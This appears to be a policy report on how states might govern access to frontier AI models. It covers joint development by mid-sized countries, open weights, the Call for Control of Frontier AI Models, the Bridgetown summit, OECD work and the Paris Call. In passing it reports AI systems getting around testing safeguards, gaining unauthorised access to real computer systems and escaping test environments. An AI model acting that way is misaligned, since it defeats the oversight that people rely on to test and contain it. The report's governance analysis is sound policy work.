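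Some needs can be met without the most powerful models, which weakens the case for a universal right to them. A ministry that needs crop advice in Wolof can probably manage without a model that finds flaws in operating systems. But a central bank that has to defend itself against attacks that use such a model may need one of similar ability.

Countries can also share the cost of computing. Chatham House points to the EU's AI Continent Action Plan, to a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and to an African initiative that develops models in African languages and prices its services in local currencies. CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, published a civil society proposal for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. This network of research centres would have a central hub and be open to researchers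 from developing countries.

Guterres has called for a global fund of 3 billion dollars to build AI capacity in developing countries, a sum he said was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*). In July 2026 the South Centre still described the fund as "proposed". The Group of 77 wants voluntary financing, so even a fund with broad support would depend on donors choosing to contribute.

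Three billion dollars would pay for a lot of training, data collection and rented computing, but it would not put developing countries at the frontier, because a single leading computing cluster cost about that much in 2025.

### The plan for "bridge powers" to build models together

Some researchers think mid-sized economies should try to build frontier models after all. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" build models jointly. These are countries with researchers, data and some computing power, but not enough to keep up with the leading developers alone.

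The researchers think such countries face two bad choices. If they rely on American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government can cut them off or demand better terms of trade. If they avoid these systems, they may fall behind economically and militarily. A partnership would run a few core research sites, and members would share the costs and receive guaranteed access to the models. Precedents include CERN and the aircraft manufacturer Airbus.

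The plan's figures show how quickly the cost of competing is rising.

| Projected cost, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| One leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

Abecassis and colleagues projected these figures from actual 2025 costs, assuming that training costs would keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and cluster costs by a factor of 1.9. The two rows overlap because the cost of a training run includes part of the hardware cost. Neither row is an annual budget, since leading companies may carry out several such projects in a year and the training figures leave out researchers' salaries.

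The researchers urge caution about these estimates, which may be too low. The head of Anthropic had predicted training runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, several times their figure for that year. At the assumed growth rate, each year spent negotiating the partnership would more than double the cost of its first leading model.

The EU alone had committed over 20 billion euros to AI computing facilities, roughly the projected price of one leading cluster in 2028. A group of rich countries could afford this, but computing power is harder to obtain. In October 2025, according to the plan's data, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States.

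Distributed training, in which data centres in several countries train one model together, could help members combine their computing power. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, support the partnership but acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models. They expect a substantial gap between European and American computing power to remain through 2030.

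The plan also depends on researchers who might return to their home countries. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. This figure includes people who were born in Canada or France, for example, and now work for American companies, so it counts potential recruits rather than researchers a partnership already has.

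Joint development would reduce members' dependence on foreign AI services, but they would still need chips, many of which American companies sell. The US government could therefore slow the partnership by restricting chips instead of models.

Poorer countries might gain much less. The founding members would decide whether to license their models, publish them or keep them for themselves, so a country outside the partnership could end up buying from another group of foreign suppliers. Abecassis and colleagues expect that withholding a model would be harder for governments with different interests, which would have to agree on it, than for a single government. That is plausible, but a country that needs assured access would want the founding agreement to guarantee it.

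Yoshua Bengio helped write this plan and also co-chairs the UN panel that advises countries to consider other routes. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different needs. Most public services can use modest systems, while the argument for joint frontier models rests mainly on defence, cybersecurity and bargaining power.

### Open weights and dangerous abilities

Opponents of wide access argue that open weights, which nobody can withdraw after release, spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. Poor countries may suffer most, because many have fewer specialists to defend their banks and power grids.

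The reactions to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in spring 2026 show that countries without such models fear both being denied access and seeing the models spread. ORF Middle East reported that Germany's central bank called for European access to the model, while the Swiss financial regulator warned that uncontrolled availability of models like it would be a "systemic risk". India's finance minister called an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national payments body.

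One answer is to publish less dangerous models freely and offer the most dangerous ones only through supervised services. The UN panel's second brief supports publishing the less dangerous models, since countries can meet many needs with narrow systems or existing open models. Supervising access to the most dangerous ones would protect countries from the spread of those models' weights while letting their banks and hospitals use the strongest defensive tools.

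This compromise depends on where the line between safe and dangerous capabilities is drawn. That line is hard to draw in a general model, because the same ability to read code can help both a student and an attacker. Developing countries have good reason to distrust a line that the United States or China draws alone, since either could set it to protect its own companies. If developing countries help choose the tests, they can challenge restrictions that lack evidence, and they will find it harder to dismiss those that the tests support.

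However, if evaluators found that a model gave substantial help with building a biological weapon, a majority vote to publish it would not reduce the risk to the states that voted against. The case for including every state is much stronger for setting general rules and terms of access than for deciding whether to publish the weights of such a model.

### Access to a service without control over it

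Users of supervised services can still lose access, as happened in June 2026. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, the US order cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO ten days after Anthropic had admitted them to Glasswing. They conclude that Europe's strongest cyber tool came from a private company, under a licence that a foreign government could revoke. Users of a supervised service also have no say in how the company trains or tests the model.

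Open weights would prevent such a shutdown, but the ORF Middle East analysis warns that the model may still have flaws hidden from the buyer. Companies that build on Chinese models may also attract the attention of American trade officials, as users of Huawei equipment did. CIPESA adds that even open models often run on someone else's commercial infrastructure.

ORF Middle East therefore advises governments to stay able to switch suppliers. A hospital network could store its records in a format that several models can read, test a second model regularly, and keep a weaker open model as an emergency backup. These measures cost much less than building a frontier model and would have reduced the disruption from the June shutdown, although the backup could not have done everything Mythos did.

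States could also negotiate better terms for the services themselves. At the Geneva session Guterres called for locked-in access for developing countries. A practical version might require published grounds for a suspension, confidential warning where possible, and time for essential services to change suppliers. The United States had made other states no such promises in June 2026. A home government that had made them could still break them in an emergency, but it would have to justify the breach to the states it had promised.

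## The case for a new international institution

A government that cuts another country's users off from an AI model does not have to justify the decision to any international body. Supporters of a new institution want a permanent organisation that sets common conditions for releasing powerful models and checks whether developers meet them.

Supporters of a new institution mainly argue that a model released in one country can do harm in every other. Criminals anywhere can run published weights, and the governments whose banks they attack had no say in the release. Hosted models can also cause harm abroad. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) running on a server in California can attack a computer in Barbados.

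Supporters also doubt that competing developers will keep voluntary promises. Suppose two developers would each accept a month of outside testing if the other did the same. If only one of them waits, it may lose customers, so both have a reason to shorten their tests. A rule that binds both removes this disadvantage. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres warned against a race to the bottom on safety standards, as WAM (2026) reported.

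There is some evidence for this argument. Several developers were slow to open their models to government testers after the Bletchley summit, though nobody has shown that competition was the cause. The Paris Call for AI safety and security, from November 2026, is a better example. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to permit some independent testing, but Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Signatories that permit this testing therefore have to compete with companies that have not agreed to it.

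A permanent body would also have staff who could follow up on promises between meetings, which the AI summits lack.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, launched the most prominent appeal for a new international institution on 21 September 2026. Stubb's office published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories cite AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

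The launch announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), listed 22 leaders from 20 countries. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them (Hindustan Times, 2026). In the latest official count, on 20 November, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gave a total of 32 states and the European Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

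The signatories make separate demands of companies, governments and UN member states. None of the demands is legally binding.

The signatories want developers to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They also want qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks".

This improves on the Bletchley testing statement, which did not specify what access evaluators would get. The Call ties access to a purpose, so what counts as sufficient depends on the risk, though it does not list types of access either. An evaluator may only need to send questions to a chat service to find out whether it refuses dangerous requests, but would have to fine-tune a downloadable model to find out whether someone could strip its safeguards.

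The signatories leave several matters open:

- They call the testing mandatory but address the demand to companies, which cannot impose a legal duty on one another. Governments would have to pass laws.
- They do not say who decides which evaluators are qualified, or when access is sufficient. If the developer decides both, it can choose a friendly evaluator and offer little.
- They do not say what happens when a model fails its tests.
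- They ask for tests before deployment, but a model can cause damage earlier, while the developer is still training or testing it. Some of the incidents that prompted the Call happened during testing.

The signatories ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". The last request would give a country without a frontier developer a claim to reliable test results, though not to the model itself.

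Incident reporting was the first part of the Call to lead to a practical proposal. Lawrence Wong, the Prime Minister of Singapore, wrote on 28 October that he had joined a virtual meeting where Støre and Stubb hosted leaders to discuss how to advance the initiative. He suggested a pilot programme in which interested countries would test secure ways to share reports, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Wong bases the idea on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. He wants reports from the businesses and governments that use frontier models, as well as from developers.

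Such a pilot needs no treaty. It would also help governments decide on access. Before letting a hospital connect to a model, for example, a government could learn that the model had escaped its test environment in another country. But companies may be reluctant to report failures that could embarrass them or show attackers a weakness, so a voluntary pilot will probably miss some of the most serious cases.

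The signatories want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution", using the mechanisms they already have as a starting point. It should be able to set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when a model passes an agreed level of ability. The wording does not commit anyone to creating the institution or to placing it inside the UN.

Some press summaries made the proposed institution sound stronger than it is. The Swiss financial site cash.ch described a body that would set binding standards and carry out inspections. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, listed among the Call's demands an institution that would summon states that cross agreed limits. Under the Call's official text, the institution would enable verification, which others might carry out, and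 bring states together to talk, but it would have no power to discipline them.

Suppose a company finds that its next model can take over the control systems of a power grid. Under the Call, independent evaluators would test the model before release. If it crossed an agreed threshold, the institution would invite states to a meeting. The Call does not say whether the company would have to wait for that meeting, or whether the states could order it to restrict the model. If the company published the weights in the meantime, the meeting would come too late. So for open-weight models, the institution would have to learn of a dangerous ability before release, and the developer would have to be required to wait.

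The thresholds are also missing. Ministers in Seoul wanted proposals for them by early 2025, and the signatories of the Call would have to take up that unfinished work.

### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026, with Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley as hosts. Berliner Zeitung reported more than 250 participants, including ministers, technology companies, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN's scientific panel. Military uses of AI were not on the agenda.

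The hosts planned no negotiated outcome. Their main proposal was a multilateral AI risk management framework, and allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what they want it to include:

- safety measures and testing methods that countries have in common
- standards for safeguards
- a minimum level of transparency
- independent testing and oversight of advanced models
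- help for every country in applying all of this.

Gill told reporters before the summit that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. Guterres likewise said no single approach would suit every country. He wanted common terms, shared lessons from serious incidents, and assessments that governments could compare.

The framework would therefore be much weaker than the institution supporters of this view want. It might help a small country decide whether to allow a foreign model into its hospitals, but it would not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing that model's weights. Independent oversight is the part that comes closest to a common condition for release, but the hosts did not say who would carry it out.

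The hosts asked states to begin discussing the framework, while Guterres asked them to develop it within the next year, which would mean by about November 2027. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to press states to meet that deadline. He plans to urge his successor to pay close attention to control of AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. States could start work on the framework at the next Global Dialogue in May 2027, but they have not yet agreed to.

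The closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Berliner Zeitung reported that it contains no firm promises of money and names no donors for the capacity fund Guterres has proposed. Gill said high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

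Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, said the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. But states negotiated no text in Bridgetown and did not formally adopt the Call's proposal for an institution.

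Mottley made the most specific request about access. She agreed that an AI developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the developer's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of the sale.

A buyer could write such a condition into a contract for a hosted service, which would give the importing country some of the control that only the supplier had during the Fable 5 shutdown. The condition would not protect the bank from an agent run from another country or from a downloaded model. For those cases, Barbados would need rules that also bind developers and users abroad. That need is the strongest reason for a small state to want an international body.

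### What different institutions would decide about access

The best-known precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and sends inspectors to check that they do not divert material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept these inspections and in return have a claim to share in peaceful nuclear technology.

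An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would give inspectors access to models or data centres, and would promise safe uses of AI to countries that accepted the rules. It would not necessarily choose who could use a particular model, just as the IAEA doesn't decide which countries may buy a reactor. The governments of supplier countries still control their reactor exports.

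The nuclear model also focuses inspections on the wrong states for AI. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the strictest inspection duties fall on states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI agency would have to inspect mainly the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based.

Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, prefers a comparison with banking. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system, but continued to supervise the rest under national rules. He proposes three layers for AI:

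1. a binding agreement on extreme risks that cross borders, meaning loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm
2. voluntary technical cooperation on testing methods, incident reports and documentation
3. full national discretion over everything else, including rules on deployment and data.

The binding layer would cover only models above a training threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations, ten to a hundred times the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. The models would also have to show abilities "well beyond the prior state of the art". Stauffacher wants the UN's scientific panel to review the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power.

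Read literally, the requirement on abilities would cover the first model that can design a dangerous virus, but not a rival's model that matches it six months later. If the rival publishes that model's weights, the less regulated model would be the more dangerous of the two. A fixed level of ability would avoid this gap, since it would apply to every model that reached it.

The panel's present terms do not suit the task either. States told it to avoid prescribing policy and to stay out of military matters, but Stauffacher's binding layer covers military misuse. States would have to change the panel's terms or give the review to another body.

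Stauffacher treats access as central to the bargain. He argues that most countries will reject binding rules if states that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He proposes shared regional computing, help with adapting open models, and public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus, whose developers published its weights, data and training method. He warns that many countries in the Global South think the NPT's promise of shared technology was never properly kept, so the help must be funded and come early. These measures would make countries less dependent on hosted frontier models, but would not oblige a supplier to keep one available.

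Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a paper from New York University paid for by Norway, suggest that states negotiate a single "roadmap" with six annexes. Three of these bear directly on access:

- Annex I would create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds at which developers must disclose information.
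- Annex III would help countries obtain computing power, data and skills through regional centres and a voluntary fund.
- Annex VI would set out options for a permanent institution, including a council, a coordination mechanism between UN agencies, or an observatory.

The roadmap would thus settle how evaluators test a model before settling what sort of body should act on the results. This order would let governments that disagree about a new institution still work on common tests. Camelli and de Mooij admit that evaluators would depend on developers to cooperate, so applying Annex I to an unwilling company would require a legal duty to cooperate.

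The plan allows 24 months for the whole process, from consultation to a negotiated text. The hope was that the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, would agree on the outline of the annexes. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs instead recorded four broad areas of emerging agreement, so the plan is behind schedule.

A related proposal, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, would begin with a treaty on general aims and procedures. States would then add protocols on particular problems, including one on public safety and security. They could join the general treaty while still arguing about release conditions, but it would do little about access until they agreed on the relevant protocol.

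About 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed a narrower body in October 2026. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, the body would set standards for containing models with advanced cyber abilities and keep a register of significant security incidents. Developers would at first keep such models disconnected from outside networks. In practice, anyone with early access, including any independent evaluators, would have to work on site.

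| Proposal | Legal force | Who could examine a model | What other countries would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | None; states would explore an institution | Qualified evaluators, with "sufficient" access | Expertise and trusted evaluations |
| Bridgetown framework | None; a basis for national systems | Independent evaluators, not yet chosen | Help with testing models locally |
| Agency on the nuclear pattern | Binding on states that join | International inspectors | A claim to safe uses, with suppliers still choosing customers |
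| Stauffacher's three layers | Binding for extreme risks only | Testers using shared methods | Open models and shared computing |
| Camelli and de Mooij's roadmap | For states to negotiate | Testers under a common framework | Computing, data and a voluntary fund |
| Scientists' containment body | Voluntary standards at first, formal oversight later | Independent overseers | An incident register, eventually public |

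None of these designs guarantees a foreign hospital or bank continued use of a particular frontier model. They would mostly govern how developers test and contain models, and offer other countries different help in return. A state that fears another shutdown like the one in June 2026 would have to ask for a separate clause on suspensions.

### The campaign for red lines

Another group of campaigners wants governments to agree first on what nobody may do. In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, they asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on clear limits for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The lead organisers were Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a non-profit.

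More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations signed the call for red lines. They include 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security Jason Clinton, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Both co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, also signed. A government that opposes red lines could cite their signatures to question the panel's neutrality, although they are two of its 40 members.

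The campaign does not endorse particular limits but gives examples. Several concern how AI is used, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch or carry out mass surveillance. One directly concerns access and would ban the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". A developer that published the weights of such an agent would clearly violate this ban. Whether a hosted service with vetted customers would also violate it depends on what negotiators mean by "uncontrolled".

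Governments are almost certain to miss the deadline. In early December 2026 they had not agreed on any such limits, and Guterres had only just asked states to begin talks on a framework with a later date. Still, the campaign has shown that employees of competing companies, and scientists in both the United States and China, can support the idea of binding limits. Agreeing on the idea is much easier than agreeing on a definition that determines whether a company may release its product.

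### Should governments enforce existing law instead?

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, considers the Call for Control too hesitant. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that society is losing control over companies, not over a technology. He told reporters that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. In his view, the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European legislation and laws against hacking. If executives faced prison and their companies faced fines in the billions, he expects the irresponsible behaviour would soon end.

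He is probably right about how long a treaty would take. Berliner Zeitung reported that states had recently extended their talks on autonomous weapons, but only until 2028. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, also thinks the bloc's AI Act is enough to deal with AI systems that escape control, even though the European Commission's president signed a call to explore a new institution.

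But penalties mostly come after the harm, and fining a developer does not undo the release of a model's weights. Hacking laws also usually require intent, which prosecutors may struggle to prove when an AI agent acted against its developer's instructions. Above all, a government can enforce its laws only against companies within its reach. Barbados has little power over a developer in California or Hangzhou and would have to rely on the authorities there.

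Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digital minister, conceded part of the criticism when NRK asked what an appeal would change. He said governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they have, because a few companies in a few countries control the most advanced research.

Governments can enforce current law while they negotiate, and national cases would show which duties are practical enough for a common standard. Emmanuel Macron, the French President, suggested to the Bridgetown summit that governments also let companies into their markets only if the companies accept the principles of the Paris Call. A government with a large market could impose that condition long before a treaty took effect, but Barbados could not do so on its own. Spielkamp's objection is therefore a weak reason not to build the institution, though it is a good reason for governments to act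 without waiting for it.

### Models are not like uranium

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that uranium is a physical material. Factories have to enrich it before anyone can use it in a weapon, and inspectors can weigh it and seal the containers. Because model weights are a computer file, a thief can copy them without removing the original, and a thousand people can use the copies at once. Counting the copies would also reveal little about what people do with them.

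Stauffacher acknowledges a version of this problem. He warns that capable models can increasingly run on users' own devices, which leaves regulators fewer central points to supervise. He concludes that governments should act quickly, while frontier AI still depends on large facilities they can identify.

Supporters of an agency can also answer that it should focus on the stage before release. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and a large data centre, all of which are hard to hide. An agency could require tests before the weights reach anyone outside the company. It is a separate technical problem whether inspectors could check compliance without seeing company secrets.

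This answer works well for the first model to reach a dangerous ability but less well for later ones, because developers learn to produce the same ability with less computing power, and smaller data centres are harder to find. An agency could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability more reliably than prevent it. The delay would be most useful if defenders in all countries could use the new model during that time to repair their systems, and the agency's rules would have to provide for this.

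## The case for agreement within smaller groups of states and the OECD

The UN's 193 member states could take years to agree on a new institution, and developers will release many models in the meantime. Supporters of smaller groups want the governments that can already test frontier models to agree first on common testing methods and terms of access. Other states could join later.

Governments with similar laws can exchange confidential test results more easily, because each knows how the others protect commercial and official secrets. Their institutes have enough specialists to repeat one another's tests and catch mistakes. A government that dislikes a proposal can stay out of it, whereas in a body that works by consensus one objection can block the proposal for everyone.

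If Britain, Canada, France and Japan agreed to recognise one another's tests of AI models, a developer could give one institute instead of four access to an unreleased model. A hospital in any of these countries could then rely on the result.

### Why a network might adapt better than one global body

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They consider it premature to centralise AI governance in a single global body, because even developers do not fully understand what their models can do, and outsiders can change a model after its release. Governments would therefore be setting the body's powers before they understood the problem.

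They also expect the closest cooperation between countries that share economic and security interests, since larger groups usually have less in common. They suggest starting with a small core of countries and expanding from there. Several forums working side by side would duplicate some effort, but if one failed, the others could carry on.

Kerry and colleagues take the internet as their model. It has no central governing body, and engineers, companies and other groups agree on its technical standards through several organisations, with limited government involvement. Kerry and colleagues concede that the internet is also a warning, because it has helped harmful information spread and engineers had to add much of its security afterwards.

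The comparison works well for testing methods and definitions, which many centres can develop at once, but less well for access to a hosted model. Data can take another route when one internet cable fails, but foreign users of Mythos 5 had no other supplier of that model when the US government cut them off in June 2026. Open weights pose the opposite problem, because one permissive country is enough to make a model available everywhere.

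### What the OECD contributes

The OECD's members and six other countries adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Under the Principles, anyone who develops or operates AI should respect human rights, be transparent, keep their systems safe and secure, and take responsibility for them. The Principles also include recommendations for governments, such as investing in research and cooperating across borders.

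Under the May 2024 revision of the Principles, people should be able to override, repair or safely take out of service any system that risks causing undue harm. On a strict reading, this would be a reason not to publish the weights of a dangerous model, since nobody can take the copies out of service, but that conclusion is not in the Principles.

The OECD's definitions have had more legal effect. In 2023 its members agreed to define an AI system as, roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU used almost the same wording in its AI Act, and so did the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, in its AI convention. A small group's text can therefore become part of binding law elsewhere. But this definition covers a spam filter as well as a frontier model, so a rule on access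 would need a much narrower one.

In a 2025 primer on AI openness, OECD analysts also found the term "open source" a poor fit for AI models. They assessed the benefits and dangers of publishing model weights by marginal risk, the risk that publication adds. Governments that use the primer can debate open models in the same terms, but they still have to decide how much added risk is too much.

Much of this work also reaches the UN. The OECD commented on the interim report of the UN's advisory body on AI in March 2024, and on the themes and structure of the Global Dialogue in April 2026. The UN's scientific panel drew on several OECD resources for its preliminary report, including a monitor of AI incidents reported in the media and a database of national AI policies. This arrangement suits both organisations, because the UN can use the OECD's data and analysts, and the OECD's work reaches the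 UN's wider membership. However, some of the evidence for a worldwide discussion then comes from an organisation to which most states do not belong.

### What companies report under the Hiroshima code

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started as the group's chair that year. Developers that follow the code assess risks before and after release, report publicly on what their models can do, and protect their weights from theft. The code sets no rule on who may use a model or when a developer may publish its weights.

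The OECD built a reporting framework for the code and opened it in February 2025. Twenty organisations reported in the first round that spring, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Others, such as Japanese telecoms companies and some small firms, were far from the frontier, so the reports cover fewer than twenty frontier developers.

The organisations describe how they look for risks, whether outside experts test their systems, how they secure model weights, and what they do about misuse after release. From this a foreign customer can learn something about a supplier's procedures, but little about whether they can get a particular model or keep it.

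The reports are also hard to compare. Participants answer the same questions in their own words, and no outside body checks the answers. Two companies might both write that independent experts tested their models before release, even if one gave the experts three weeks and fine-tuning access and the other gave them two days with a chat window. The OECD could fix much of this by asking how long each test lasted, what kind of access the evaluator had and who the evaluator was.

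An opinion article, TV BUS's *¡El G7 no debe acelerar sino asegurar la IA!*, argues that the process soon lost its early momentum and that the G7 turned in 2025 from safety to winning customers' trust. On 29 May 2026 the group's digital ministers welcomed a few more companies to the process, which the article treats as a sign that they had little else to announce. That is harsh, since a reporting scheme needs participants, but nobody checks the answers companies give, and a few extra reports do not make up for that.

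### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. A country can take part without building a new agency. France, for example, pooled the work of existing bodies for cybersecurity, computer science, measurement and digital regulation without creating a separate legal entity, according to Finyear's *IA : création de l'INESIA*.

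The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as the British institute has, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* explains that many people had taken the old label to mean that the institutes worried mainly about human extinction, though much of their work concerned risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The network works to improve tests, as its new name suggests, and does not decide who may use a model.

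In the network's first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 and learned that small differences in how testers set up a test can change its result. This matters for any agreement to recognise foreign tests, because two honest institutes could get different results for the same model.

In 2025 the institutes tested two more open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. On average, safeguards were somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. The testers also found that when another AI model graded the answers, people had to check the grades. Kenya's membership is useful here, since a group of only rich countries might not have thought to test in Swahili.

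In both exercises the institutes used models that anyone could download, so they did not need a developer's consent. Fewer institutes have had access to unreleased models. Tech Policy Press reports that the American and British institutes jointly assessed OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, before the models were released. The network's ten members have shown that they can develop a method together, but not that developers will let all of them use it on an unreleased model.

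### The G7 and "trusted partners"

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, just after the US order cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to let countries or companies outside the United States use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to a Reuters report in Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. A diplomat told Bloomberg that officials would formally vet the partners to make sure they posed no risk to national security, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *ماكرون يبحث عن طريقة لتجاوز حظر ترامب على نماذج «أنثروبيك»*.

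Such a scheme would be the most direct agreement on access that any group of states has made. It could give a French hospital or a Japanese bank a way to qualify for a restricted model, which neither Project Glasswing nor the June order offered.

French President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could switch it off at any moment, and he called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). He also promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down.

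Macron expected progress within weeks. But in the part of their joint statement that Reuters described, the leaders only asked officials and regulators to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Although the US government withdrew its order on 30 June, it was still unclear in August whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The Évian talks had therefore not settled how the next emergency would be handled.

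### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Macron tried again with a different group on 9 November 2026, when he brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. Six states signed the resulting declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the ten companies that signed as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil society organisations also signed.

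The prime ministers of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but were not among the first signatories, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. No official EU representative was on the list of participants, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken* noted, although the EU makes many of the rules that would apply.

In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories say they want AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". They commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools that keep pace with the models' abilities. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the consequences of these commitments.

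Developers promised to:

- inform the public about the abilities, limitations and known risks of their advanced models
- help qualified independent experts to evaluate them
- set up mechanisms for interrupting a model's operation
- strengthen their internal oversight.

Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and they plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories want better early warnings of serious incidents and will consider creating a special mechanism for international cooperation.

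For countries without testers of their own, the most useful promise is a public repository of evaluation results in a standard format. The evaluations will concentrate on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and on loss of control. A health ministry considering a model could look up its results and compare them with a rival's. But the signatories will publish only "non-sensitive" results, and the results that matter most for access are often sensitive. If a test shows exactly how a model helps someone attack a power grid, publishing the details would help attackers. Officials in other countries would need a confidential way to see such results.

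A company can keep the promise of shutdown mechanisms for models it hosts, but not for weights it has already published. A developer that took the promise literally would have to keep its frontier models on its own servers. Several signatories publish weights, so they presumably don't take it literally.

Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, dpa-AFX reported. By his count, the number of national leaders had tripled. This supports the claim that a small group can start and others will follow, although the text the newcomers joined requires little of governments.

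### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

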